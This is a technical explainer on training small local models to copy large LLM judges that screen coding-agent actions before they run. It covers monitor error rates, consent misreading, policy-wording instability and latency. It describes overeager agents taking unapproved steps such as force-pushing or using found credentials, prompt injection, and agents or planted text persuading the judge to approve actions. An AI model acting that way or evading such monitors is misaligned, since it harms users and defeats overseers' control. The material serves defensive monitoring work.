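# Training a small local model to copy a large judge and screen each agent action before it runs

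## What it means to screen each action, and why copy a large judge

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a user's task by calling tools to run commands, edit files and send web requests. An action screen checks each of these calls before it runs and allows or blocks it. A large language model can do this job well because whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for. But using one to check every command takes time, costs money and usually sends a record of the work to a remote server. Developers have therefore begun to train small models that run on the user's own machine and copy the large model's decisions. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation.

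The older safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve each action, and it works poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) caught it. After 50 or more earlier prompts in a session, the share fell to about 5%. The exact figure may not carry over to ordinary use, because Anthropic sells an automated alternative and the testers were not working on their own projects.

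### The agent loop and the place of the check

An agent works in a loop. The user states a task, and the model proposes one tool call, which is an *action*. The surrounding software executes the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. The *trajectory* is the record so far: the user's messages, the actions and what the tools returned. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the screening task as a function

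$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

where $a_t$ is the action proposed at step $t$, $H_t$ the earlier actions and their results, $u$ the user's request, $T$ the descriptions of the available tools and $y_t$ the *verdict*. The result of $a_t$ is missing from the right-hand side, because the action has not yet run. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which treats agents that do security testing, adds one more function, which selects the parts of the trajectory that reach the judge. That selection matters a good deal for a small model with room for only a short input.

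The screen runs after the agent proposes an action and before the action executes, so the agent waits at every screened step. The reason to accept this wait is that an agent's mistakes take effect at once. A person can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent that produces a wrong action "has already acted" (*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 2026). The same paper notes that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy, so filtering what the agent reads cannot replace checking what it does.

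### An example: "clean up old branches"

Many software teams keep their code in Git, a system that records versions. A branch is a separate line of work. Developers have branches on their own machines, and the team shares another set on a server, the remote. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the screen in the company's coding agent, includes a case from its incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote, built a pattern to pick some out and issued a command to delete them. With invented branch names, the record and the verdict look like this:

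| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User's message | clean up old branches |
| Earlier action | `git branch -r` (lists the branches on the remote) |
| Proposed action | `git push origin --delete fix/login spike/cache release-2.3` |
| Verdict | block |
| Rationale | The request does not mention the shared remote or name any branch. Deletion there affects other people and may be irreversible. The user may have meant local branches only. |

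The command is ordinary and would be right in other circumstances, so the verdict depends on whether the user's words cover it. Under the rules in *permission modes*, Anthropic's product documentation, an approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. A user who wrote "delete fix/login, spike/cache and release-2.3 on origin" would have authorised exactly this command, but "You can delete branches" would not have been enough.

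Some screens have a third verdict, *ask*. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) reserves it for admissible actions whose intent or target the user has left unclear, and reserves refusal for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user meant. Under that scheme, the branch deletion is a natural case for asking. Whether an action is blocked therefore depends partly on which verdicts are available, and a small model trained on two verdicts cannot learn to distinguish actions that should never run from those that should run only after checking.

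The table omits the list of branches that the first command returned. Anthropic withholds tool results from its judge so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the verdict. As a result, the judge cannot determine from the record whether these branches are old or whose they are. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, such as asking which branches the user meant.

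### Neighbouring tasks that look similar

Text moderation classifies what a message says, so it would not flag anything in the branch example. Mou and colleagues tested text moderation models on tool calls, and the results depended on the source of the harm. Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 81% of unsafe calls in a set built around harmful user requests, where the wording reveals the purpose. In a set where the user's request was harmless and the attack came from elsewhere, it caught 22%. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, another moderation model, caught only 1.7% of the unsafe calls in that second set, yet its accuracy was 70.6%, slightly below the 71.1% that allowing every call would achieve. A guard model that Mou and colleagues trained on tool calls caught 89.5%.

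Reviewing a finished trajectory is also a different job, because the reviewer has more evidence, including what the deletion removed, but can no longer prevent the loss of the branches. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for messages between agents. Checking messages before delivery delays every one, while monitoring copies adds no delay but only allows a response afterwards. Doing well on complete records therefore doesn't show that a judge can rule on a partial one.

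### Counting the errors

A screen can let a dangerous action through or stop a harmless one. The table gives the standard measures and applies them to an example of 10,000 screened actions, assuming 100 are dangerous. The example uses the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false block rate that Anthropic reports for its own judge, which come from two separate sets of actions.

| Measure | Definition | Worked case |
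|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Dangerous actions as a share of all screened actions | 100 of 10,000 = 1% |
| Miss rate | Share of dangerous actions that the screen allows | 17 of 100 = 17% |
| Recall | Share of dangerous actions that the screen stops (1 minus the miss rate) | 83 of 100 = 83% |
| False block rate | Share of harmless actions that the screen stops | 40 of 9,900 = 0.4% |
| Precision | Share of blocks that fall on dangerous actions | 83 of 123 = 67% |

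Precision depends on the base rate $\pi$ as well as on the screen. With recall $r$ and false block rate $f$, it equals

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, the same screen's precision drops from 67% to 17%, so about five of every six blocks fall on harmless work. The share of dangerous actions depends on which actions reach the screen. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where they needed no review. The reviewing model examined the other 720 and denied 7.

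Those figures also show a weakness in the most obvious measure of a copy, its *agreement* with the large judge. A small model that allowed every action would agree with OpenAI's reviewer on 713 of 720 actions, or 99%, but would block nothing. Agreement is therefore of little use unless it is reported separately for the actions that the judge blocked.

False blocks add up over a session. If each harmless action has the same chance $f$ of a false block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ actions is

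$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If the screen wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance of at least one false block in 200 screened harmless actions is $1 - 0.996^{200}$, or about 55%. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 87%. Keeping it below 10% would require no more than about one false block in 1,900 harmless actions.

False blocks cluster, because an agent that has just been wrongly blocked often tries something similar and is wrongly blocked again. The formula ignores this by treating false blocks as independent. Clustering leaves the average at 0.8 false blocks per session but concentrates them in fewer sessions, so the share of affected sessions falls below 55%. At Gusto, a company that Anthropic cites as a customer, about 10% of sessions included a denial of any kind. Either clustering or short sessions could explain the gap between 10% and 55%, since at a false block rate of 0.4% the formula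 gives 10% for sessions with only 26 screened actions. The harm also depends on what happens after a block. If the agent can carry on, it only has to retry once, but if the session ends, a rate of 0.4% is too high for long tasks.

The same calculation applies to misses. An agent that attempts five unrelated dangerous actions against a screen with a 17% miss rate has about a 61% chance of getting at least one through.

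### Making the copy

Distillation starts from a collection of recorded actions, each with the trajectory that led up to it. The *large judge* rules on each action, and the small model, the *student*, learns from these rulings. A *hard label* is the verdict alone, such as "block" for the branch deletion. A *soft label* gives a probability for each possible verdict, such as 0.70 for block, 0.25 for ask and 0.05 for allow, and so records that the case was close. The student can also learn from the judge's written reasons, the *rationale*. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces soft labels to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and training on rationales to Hsieh and colleagues in 2023.

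After training, the student can run as a *sidecar*, a separate process on the same machine as the agent. The agent's software sends the student the record and the proposed action, then waits for the verdict. Because the two are separate, a developer can change the safety policy by retraining only the student. Doubtful actions can still go to the large judge or to a person, a step called *escalation*.

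Lower cost is the easiest benefit to document. Weng and colleagues at PayPal needed to classify about 148,000 records of finished coding sessions for a training corpus. A frontier model cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, while a small model trained on such a judge's labels cost about $0.06. These figures show how much copying a judge can save, but they don't measure safety. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) puts the general cost gap at 40 to 400 times per decision. The guide is one practitioner's work, drafted with the help of language models, but PayPal's ratio of about 100 falls within its range.

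PayPal's other reason was privacy. Session transcripts contain source code, internal hostnames and sometimes secrets, and Weng and colleagues did not trust automatic redaction to find them all. On a phone, the exposed data is more personal. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) note in *MobileGrail* that a cloud judge receives every screen the agent visits, including payments and medical records. A local judge has a smaller privacy benefit when the agent itself runs on a remote model, because that model's provider already has the trajectory. Escalation also removes some of the benefit.

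A local screen also works without a network connection. Anthropic documents that Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict, which is safe but stops the agent from taking any step that needs review. Working offline matters most when the agent's own model is also local. A local screen also avoids the delay of a round trip to a server, though slow hardware can offset the time saved. On a phone, the fastest version that Zhang and colleagues built took 4.7 seconds, compared with 5.1 for the cloud judge.

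The drawback is that the small model judges less accurately than the large one. Zhang and colleagues trained a student with 2 billion parameters on the labels of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large commercial model. On their test set, the large judge recognised and blocked 95.5% of the actions that committed a violation. The student blocked 71.4% after distillation and 76.2% after a further round of reinforcement learning. The judge blocked at least one action in 7.6% of harmless tasks, and the final student did so in 15.7%. The student's rate was still far below the 75.7% for the same small model with only a prompt.

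Other evidence suggests that false blocks are harder to avoid than missed harmful actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) compares general-purpose judges of different sizes and finds that recall levels off even with a small judge, while precision improves with greater capability. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), a local judge with 14 billion parameters stopped over 98% of malicious tool calls, with a false block rate between 9.7% and 20.1%. Even at the lower rate, a session of 200 harmless actions would have about 19 false blocks. Neither result comes from a distilled student, so both are baselines for distillation to improve on.

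The branch example suggests why precision is hard. A small model can easily learn that deleting from a shared remote is dangerous, but if it learned only that, it would block both the user who named all three branches and the user who named none. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 35 pairs of steps in which the action was the same and only the user's authorisation differed. One version of their student model judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs. A small guard's own earlier decisions can also mislead it. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after correctly releasing one item, such a guard tended to release a similar but restricted one without checking its status.

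Replacing the judge with a student raises two questions. Is the student fast enough to screen every action before it runs? Do its decisions still match the judge's when the command is the same and only the user's meaning has changed?

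## The large judge: what it sees, how it decides and how often it errs

The student learns the judge's mistakes along with its correct decisions. If the judge's verdict on the same action varies between runs, no student can match every verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the fullest accounts of such judges. Anthropic built auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI built Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex.

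### Which actions reach Claude Code's judge

Fixed rules let Claude Code read and search files without review, and edit files inside the project, where version control keeps the old copies. The judge examines nearly everything else, which Anthropic lists as shell commands, web requests, external tools, changes to files outside the project and the launch of subagents (further agents that handle part of a task). Users can write rules that let particular commands through. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because it would let an agent do almost anything without review. A student that replaces this judge would review the same kinds of actions, so its training data should contain few file reads and many shell commands.

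Anthropic tuned the judge to catch two faults it had seen in its own models, overeagerness and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the task but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a login credential it happened to find. An agent making an honest mistake might treat a shared resource as its own. The judge should also block dangerous actions when hostile text has hijacked the agent or when the agent is pursuing a goal of its own, but Anthropic had fewer real examples of these cases.

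### What the judge receives

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own prose. Anthropic removes the prose because the agent could otherwise persuade the judge to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to it. On Anthropic's set of overeager actions, the judge performed worse when it was also given the agent's prose and the tool results. It had the fewest misses when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

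Without tool results, the judge also lacks facts such as who owned the branches in the earlier example. Anthropic has since used its own software to collect some of the missing facts. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the judge. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, the judge also receives information on whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. A screen on the user's machine could gather the same facts without showing the student any text from a web page.

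### The rules and the two stages

The judge's prompt has a fixed part, which explains how to interpret a command and how to recognise the user's permission. Users can change three other parts: what counts as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. At launch the prompt had more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
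- trusting things without good reason, such as running code from an unfamiliar source
- skipping review or interfering with other people's work

The judge checks the block rules, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorised the action. One exception lets the agent install software packages that the project already lists. The judge has to assess what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the judge evaluates the script's contents.

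The rules have kept changing. The list in Anthropic's current documentation has more than 40 entries. The August announcement added leaks of code and secrets as a category the judge should never approve, even if the user asks. A student trained on verdicts from the launch version would have learned an outdated policy.

Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, "block" or "allow". If it outputs "allow", the action runs. If it outputs "block", the same model receives the same input again and writes out its reasoning before giving the final verdict. Anthropic measured the errors before and after the second stage.

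| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses | 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first stage flagged but doesn't review those it allowed, so it can only reduce false blocks and add misses. In this judge, the second stage's written reasoning removed about 95% of the false blocks, but it also led the judge to release some actions it should have blocked, which roughly tripled the miss rate. Developers who distil such a judge have to choose which stage's verdicts to copy.

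The 17% figure rests on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic data leaks, with 1,000 cases, the interval is 4.4% to 7.3%. The 52 cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 of the 52 cases, which is not a whole number, so the figure is presumably an average over repeated runs. If so, the judge's verdict on some of these cases varied between runs.

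### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared project. The agent tried to tidy it with a force push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The user had referred to that pull request but had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the judge treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one.

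Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the current documentation, an approval must name the specific danger and covers only one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. Anthropic's later results come from different test sets, so they don't show whether these rules lowered the 17%.

The consent error is a particular problem for distillation because each miss enters the training data as a dangerous action labeled "allow", next to a vague message from the user. The student learns that a vague message is enough to show consent. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would repeat the error, so the correction has to come from people who check the labels or from a judge that applies a stricter standard for consent.

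### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic also ran its judge on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. The judge blocked 937 of them (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. The judge blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had blocked. Both missed the remaining 110. The judge's block rate stayed level in long sessions, while the testers' rate fell. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, so the test is weak evidence of how the judge performs when the right decision depends on what the user meant.

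Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

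Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the judge by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the judge mainly by giving it more information about the environment. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, then fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss just under 8%, so most of the improvement appears to carry over to unseen attacks. Because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

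### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's judge reviews only the agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, these are requests to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside the permitted folders, use a tool that requires approval or open a new website in the agent's browser.

The reviewer is a Codex agent. It receives a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and, unlike Anthropic's judge, their outputs. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to get missing information, though it rarely does. In the branch example, this reviewer could find out which branches exist and perhaps who made them. This access also exposes it to text that an attacker or the agent may have written. Trębacz and colleagues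 report that, in their own adversarial testing, they found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

On a sample of internal requests from March 2026 that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. The 0.9% it denied is only a rough estimate of its false-block rate, because people approve many requests without reading them and some of the denials may have been right. To measure misses, Trębacz and colleagues used partly synthetic tests, in which Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections (planted text that redirects the agent) across three categories of attack, and 90.2% across all categories. They consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

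OpenAI's 90.3% is not comparable with the 83% of overeager actions that Anthropic's judge stopped, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Anthropic's judge did better on synthetic data leaks than on those real cases, at 94.3%.

A direct comparison exists, but Anthropic commissioned it and it reveals little about the judges. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without any judge, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. That drop can't be attributed to the reviewer alone, because full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer.

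Trębacz and colleagues also state that, in their evaluations, more powerful models are better at both detecting risk and working out what the user intended, but they publish no figures for this. *AgentTrust* supports the claim only in part, since its stronger judge made fewer false blocks but caught few additional dangerous actions. Both findings support choosing a more capable teacher to avoid blocking legitimate work.

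### Which models do the judging now

Auto mode's judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic introduced the feature in March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers review the actions instead, using a model that the documentation does not name. The error rates in the table above therefore describe an earlier version of the judge.

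OpenAI's judge is harder to identify. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 OpenAI replaced the fixed model name in the Codex code with the label "codex-auto-review". OpenAI's servers decide which model that label means, so the company can change the judge without changing the software on the user's machine. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the model was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. According to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer, so this may no longer be true.

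Vaughan suggests that the label allows for a later move to a smaller, specialised reviewer, but this is his inference, and neither company describes its judge as a small distilled model. The published error rates come from large general-purpose models, so they can serve as targets for a student model but don't show that it could reach them.

### How verdicts change when the policy is reworded

A judge's verdict may also depend on how its policy is phrased. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave judges recorded agent trajectories and a short safety policy, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning by restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions and threshold, among other things.

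A model can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also ran every identical prompt three times. They used temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise random variation. They then subtracted this rerun noise from the rate at which rewording changed the verdict:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

Another test compared a strict version of the policy with a lenient one to check that the judges were using the policy at all. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, as it should.

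| Judge | Rerun noise | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved | Flips counted as unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 31% |

In the headline result, equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond rerun noise. That maximum was for DeepSeek when the exceptions were moved. The full results include a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini when the sentence structure changed, but Gemini had fewer usable cases because some of its answers were malformed.

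Weng, Feng and Xie call a flip unreasonable if the policy's meaning stayed the same and the case was clear, meaning that human labels under a strict and a lenient standard agreed. Between 18% and 43% of the four smaller models' flips met this definition. They treat these figures as an upper bound because rewrites that move an exception might change its emphasis. Without those rewrites, the range is 15.1% to 34.4%. The count also includes flips that a plain rerun could have produced. That explains how GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model in the test, could have no extra flips from rewording and still have 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. Its flips seem to come from ordinary inconsistency rather than sensitivity to phrasing.

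The study used complete trajectories and a policy with six rules, so its percentages may not apply to judges that screen single actions under dozens of rules. Its finding that different judges flipped their verdicts on largely different cases is still relevant. Much of the instability therefore comes from the individual judge, and a small model trained to copy one judge will learn that judge's quirks.

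### Why an unstable judge limits agreement

Rerun noise puts a ceiling on how well any student can score. Suppose the judge blocks a given action with probability $p$ each time it runs. Two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The best a student can do is always give the judge's more common verdict, and it will then disagree with a single run with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. For every value of $p$,

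$$p(1-p) \;\le\; \min(p,\,1-p) \;\le\; 2p(1-p)$$

Averaged over all actions, the lowest possible disagreement is therefore between half the rerun noise and all of it. With GPT-5.4-mini's noise of 6.8%, a perfect student would agree with a single run of the judge in 93.2% to 96.6% of cases. A student that scored above 96.6% on a large test would probably have done so by chance.

In live use, most actions are plainly harmless and the judge will rarely give inconsistent verdicts on them, so the ceiling on the student's overall agreement with the judge should be higher. The inconsistent verdicts are probably concentrated among the doubtful actions, where the student's agreement matters most.

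If a developer labels the training data under one wording of the policy and later tests the student against the judge under another, disagreement rises even though the rules are the same. DeepSeek's rerun noise and its extra flips when the exceptions moved add up to about 14% disagreement with itself. A student trained under a single wording would copy the effects of that wording as if they were part of the policy.

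### Choosing a teacher

These findings affect four decisions that a developer makes before collecting labels. One is to fix the judge's model version. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the training set will contain labels from two different judges, and a product name such as "codex-auto-review" doesn't show that the model has changed. Claude Code now has a setting that assigns the review to a specific model version, though it does not apply in every session. Developers have more control if they call a named version directly or run an open model whose files they keep.

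A developer should write the policy down and keep it unchanged during labelling. OpenAI publishes the default policy for Auto-review, and Claude Code can print its default rules, so a developer can start from either. The position of an exception can change a verdict, which effectively makes the wording part of the teacher, so it is worth testing a few equivalent versions on the developer's own cases first. In the study by Weng, Feng and Xie, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. A developer who wants the student to learn from reasons should also ask the judge for them, because in most sessions Claude Code now returns only the name of the rule an action broke.

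Running the judge several times on each action reduces the noise. If it blocks an action on 70% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of giving the less common verdict, while a majority vote over five runs has about a 16% chance. The fraction of runs that block the action can also serve as a soft label. Repetition doesn't correct the consent error if the judge makes it on every run.

Finally, the judge should receive the same inputs as the student. Suppose two users each ask an agent to cancel their job, and the agent issues the same command both times. A judge that reads tool outputs may allow the command for one user, because the output shows that the job belongs to them, and block it for the other. If the student receives only messages and commands, it gets two identical inputs with opposite labels and can't learn the difference. The developer can add the job's owner to the student's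 input or withhold it from the judge. Withholding it leaves the judge less informed, but the student can then learn from every label.

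## How much time a check may take

The agent waits for a verdict at every screened step, so a student that judges well can still be too slow to use. The *latency budget* is the longest time a check may add to one step. Whether a student stays within this budget depends largely on how much text it writes. The total wait over a task also depends on how many actions need checking.

### Where the time goes

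The delay of one check is the sum of three parts:

$$L = t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{read}} + n \, t_{\text{token}}$$

Here $t_{\text{queue}}$ is the wait for a free processor, $t_{\text{read}}$ is the time to process the input, $n$ is the number of output tokens (words or pieces of words), and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the time to produce each one. An output token takes much longer than an input token because a language model processes its input tokens largely in parallel but needs a separate pass to produce each output token.

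Queueing matters most on a shared server. On a user's own machine the queue is usually empty, but checks can have to wait if the agent launches several subagents or the agent's own model uses the same graphics processor (GPU).

Caching reduces the reading time. Every check starts with the same policy text, so the software can process that text once, store the result and reuse it in later checks. The policy text has to come first and stay identical, because any change forces the model to reprocess everything after it. The software can also cache the trajectory if it only adds new steps at the end.

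Storing the model's weights at lower precision mainly reduces the time per token, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 8 bits, so the lower precision can nearly halve the fetching time. But rounding the weights can flip close verdicts, which is a reason to test the student at the precision it will run at.

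A shorter output reduces $n$. A verdict alone can fit in one token, while a written reason takes dozens. A classification head, an extra output layer that scores each possible verdict, needs no written tokens.

### A worked budget

Chen and colleagues timed two guards over 277 agent steps on the same NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. SAFETY SENTRY, their own guard with 4 billion parameters, took 1.57 seconds per step and generated about 78 tokens. Although Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, has 8 billion parameters, it took 0.15 seconds per step and generated 3 tokens. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, so SAFETY SENTRY added 42% to the agent's time and Llama Guard 3 added 4%.

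Dividing the extra 1.42 seconds by the extra 75 tokens gives about 19 ms per token, which leaves roughly 0.09 seconds for queueing and reading. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that two different models are equally fast. But SAFETY SENTRY's time per token can't be much higher, because even if generating tokens took all 1.57 seconds, each of the 78 tokens would take about 20 ms.

If a check may add at most 10% to the agent's step, or 0.375 seconds, the student can write about 15 tokens, which is enough for a verdict and the name of a rule but not for an explanation. Over 200 steps, which take the agent twelve and a half minutes without screening, SAFETY SENTRY would add more than five minutes and Llama Guard would add 30 seconds.

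The order of the output also affects the wait. SAFETY SENTRY writes its reasoning first, then a verdict token, then an explanation for the user. The agent's software can act as soon as the verdict appears. If 40 of the 78 tokens came after it, the agent would wait about 0.76 seconds less. Chen and colleagues defend the explanation by arguing that a person who receives only "unsafe" has to re-examine the whole record. That argument applies to actions that the guard stops. For an allowed action, the software could end the output at the verdict.

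### Timings from other systems

Uber runs a guard with a much tighter limit. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks users' requests to an agent and the agent's final replies, but not its tool calls. Uber aims for 90% of checks to finish in under 100 ms. This target is a fixed fraction of the application's total response time, chosen so that users don't notice the check. Models called through OpenAI's and Anthropic's public APIs could not meet it consistently because of network and serving delays, which supports running the guard locally.

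Uber's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It runs at 8-bit precision and outputs a single token, so processing the input takes nearly all the time. The server caches the fixed instructions and policy, which make up about 93% of the input. In a load test on one accelerator, with 5 to 50 requests per second, the median check took 19 to 25 ms and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61 ms.

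These figures exclude network and application time. Pal and colleagues give a median of 95 ms for the same model in their comparison of candidate models. They say their new serving system cut the time by about 30%, so most of the gap presumably comes from different inputs or test conditions.

The comparison also shows the risk of choosing a model for speed alone. Qwen2.5-3B was the fastest, at 81 ms, but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the larger model approved 99% to 100%. These models worked from a prompt, and distillation might narrow the gap. However, Pal and colleagues decided against a fine-tuned classifier because it did worse on agents missing from its training data and needed retraining when the rules changed. A student built for one agent avoids the first problem but would still need retraining when the rules change.

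Uber's design would also be hard to copy on a user's machine. At 8 bits per weight, 30 billion parameters need about 30 GB of memory, more than most laptops have free.

Guards that make several model calls are far slower. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared guards for an agent that carries out tasks in a simulated household. They measured the guard's own time over a whole harmless task, which may include many actions:

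| How the guard decides | Guard's own time per task |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 0.00 s |
| One fine-tuned model | 0.12–0.60 s |
| Rules that call a large model to interpret the scene | 7.59 s |
| Several models that debate the instruction | 9.72 s |
| Rules that call a large model before every action | 22.81 s |

The household timings don't transfer directly to a coding agent, but the gaps between the designs are large enough to be informative. The study also shows that total task time can be misleading. With one guard, the agent appeared to finish in 96% of the time it took without any guard, but Wang and colleagues had included blocked tasks in that figure. Blocked tasks end early, so a guard that blocks too much can look fast.

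### Checking every call or only the final reply

Developers disagree about when to run the check. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, check the full trajectory once, just before the agent's final reply reaches the user. They argue that a long task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, so checking each one would make the agent noticeably slower. They also chose this point because the common agent frameworks all allow a check there, but differ in where else they allow one.

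Mou and colleagues take the opposite view and check each call before it runs. They agree that latency matters and reject guards with elaborate reasoning pipelines as too slow. Their system also sends the guard's feedback to the agent so that it can correct the action and continue. In their tests, this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10% under prompt-injection attack.

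The latency argument depends on how much the guard writes. Liu and colleagues report the time to the first token, the time for each later token and the average output length for several guards, which together give the total time per check. The table uses their results on ClawSafety, one of their three test sets. The last column assumes a task with 50 checks of the same length.

| Guard | First token | Each later token | Output tokens | One check | Fifty checks |
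|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.08 s | 12 ms | 3 | 0.10 s | 5 s |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 0.10 s | 11 ms | 8 | 0.17 s | 9 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 0.18 s | 15 ms | 367 | 5.6 s | 4.7 min |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 0.29 s | 21 ms | 409 | 8.8 s | 7.3 min |

Liu and colleagues point out that the first token arrives in under a second, but the verdict comes after a written analysis, and the whole output takes several seconds. A guard this slow can hardly run at every call. Llama Guard could check 50 calls in less time than the larger AgentDoG model needs for one. Long outputs are what make checking every call impractical, so a student that writes only a verdict largely avoids the problem.

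Checking only the final reply cannot prevent harm that an earlier action has already done. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend adding checks on selected tool calls, permission rules and human approval for high-risk actions. Their evaluation covers only cases in which blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. They kept only 35 cases from one test set because many of the original attacks did their damage earlier. Even in the cases they kept, 19% to 43% of replies were still unsafe with the 4B model as the guard, depending on the test set, compared with 42% to 94% without a guard.

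A check on each call has its own gaps. Liu and colleagues argue that some failures become visible only over several steps, so a rule that examines one call at a time will miss them. Mou and colleagues partly address this by also giving their guard the earlier steps, but some of the harmful sequence may still run before the pattern becomes clear. A screen that examines only tool calls also misses a secret in the agent's final reply, which is not a tool call. The screen has to check calls before they run, and a final check on the reply can cover what the screen misses.

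### Making fewer checks

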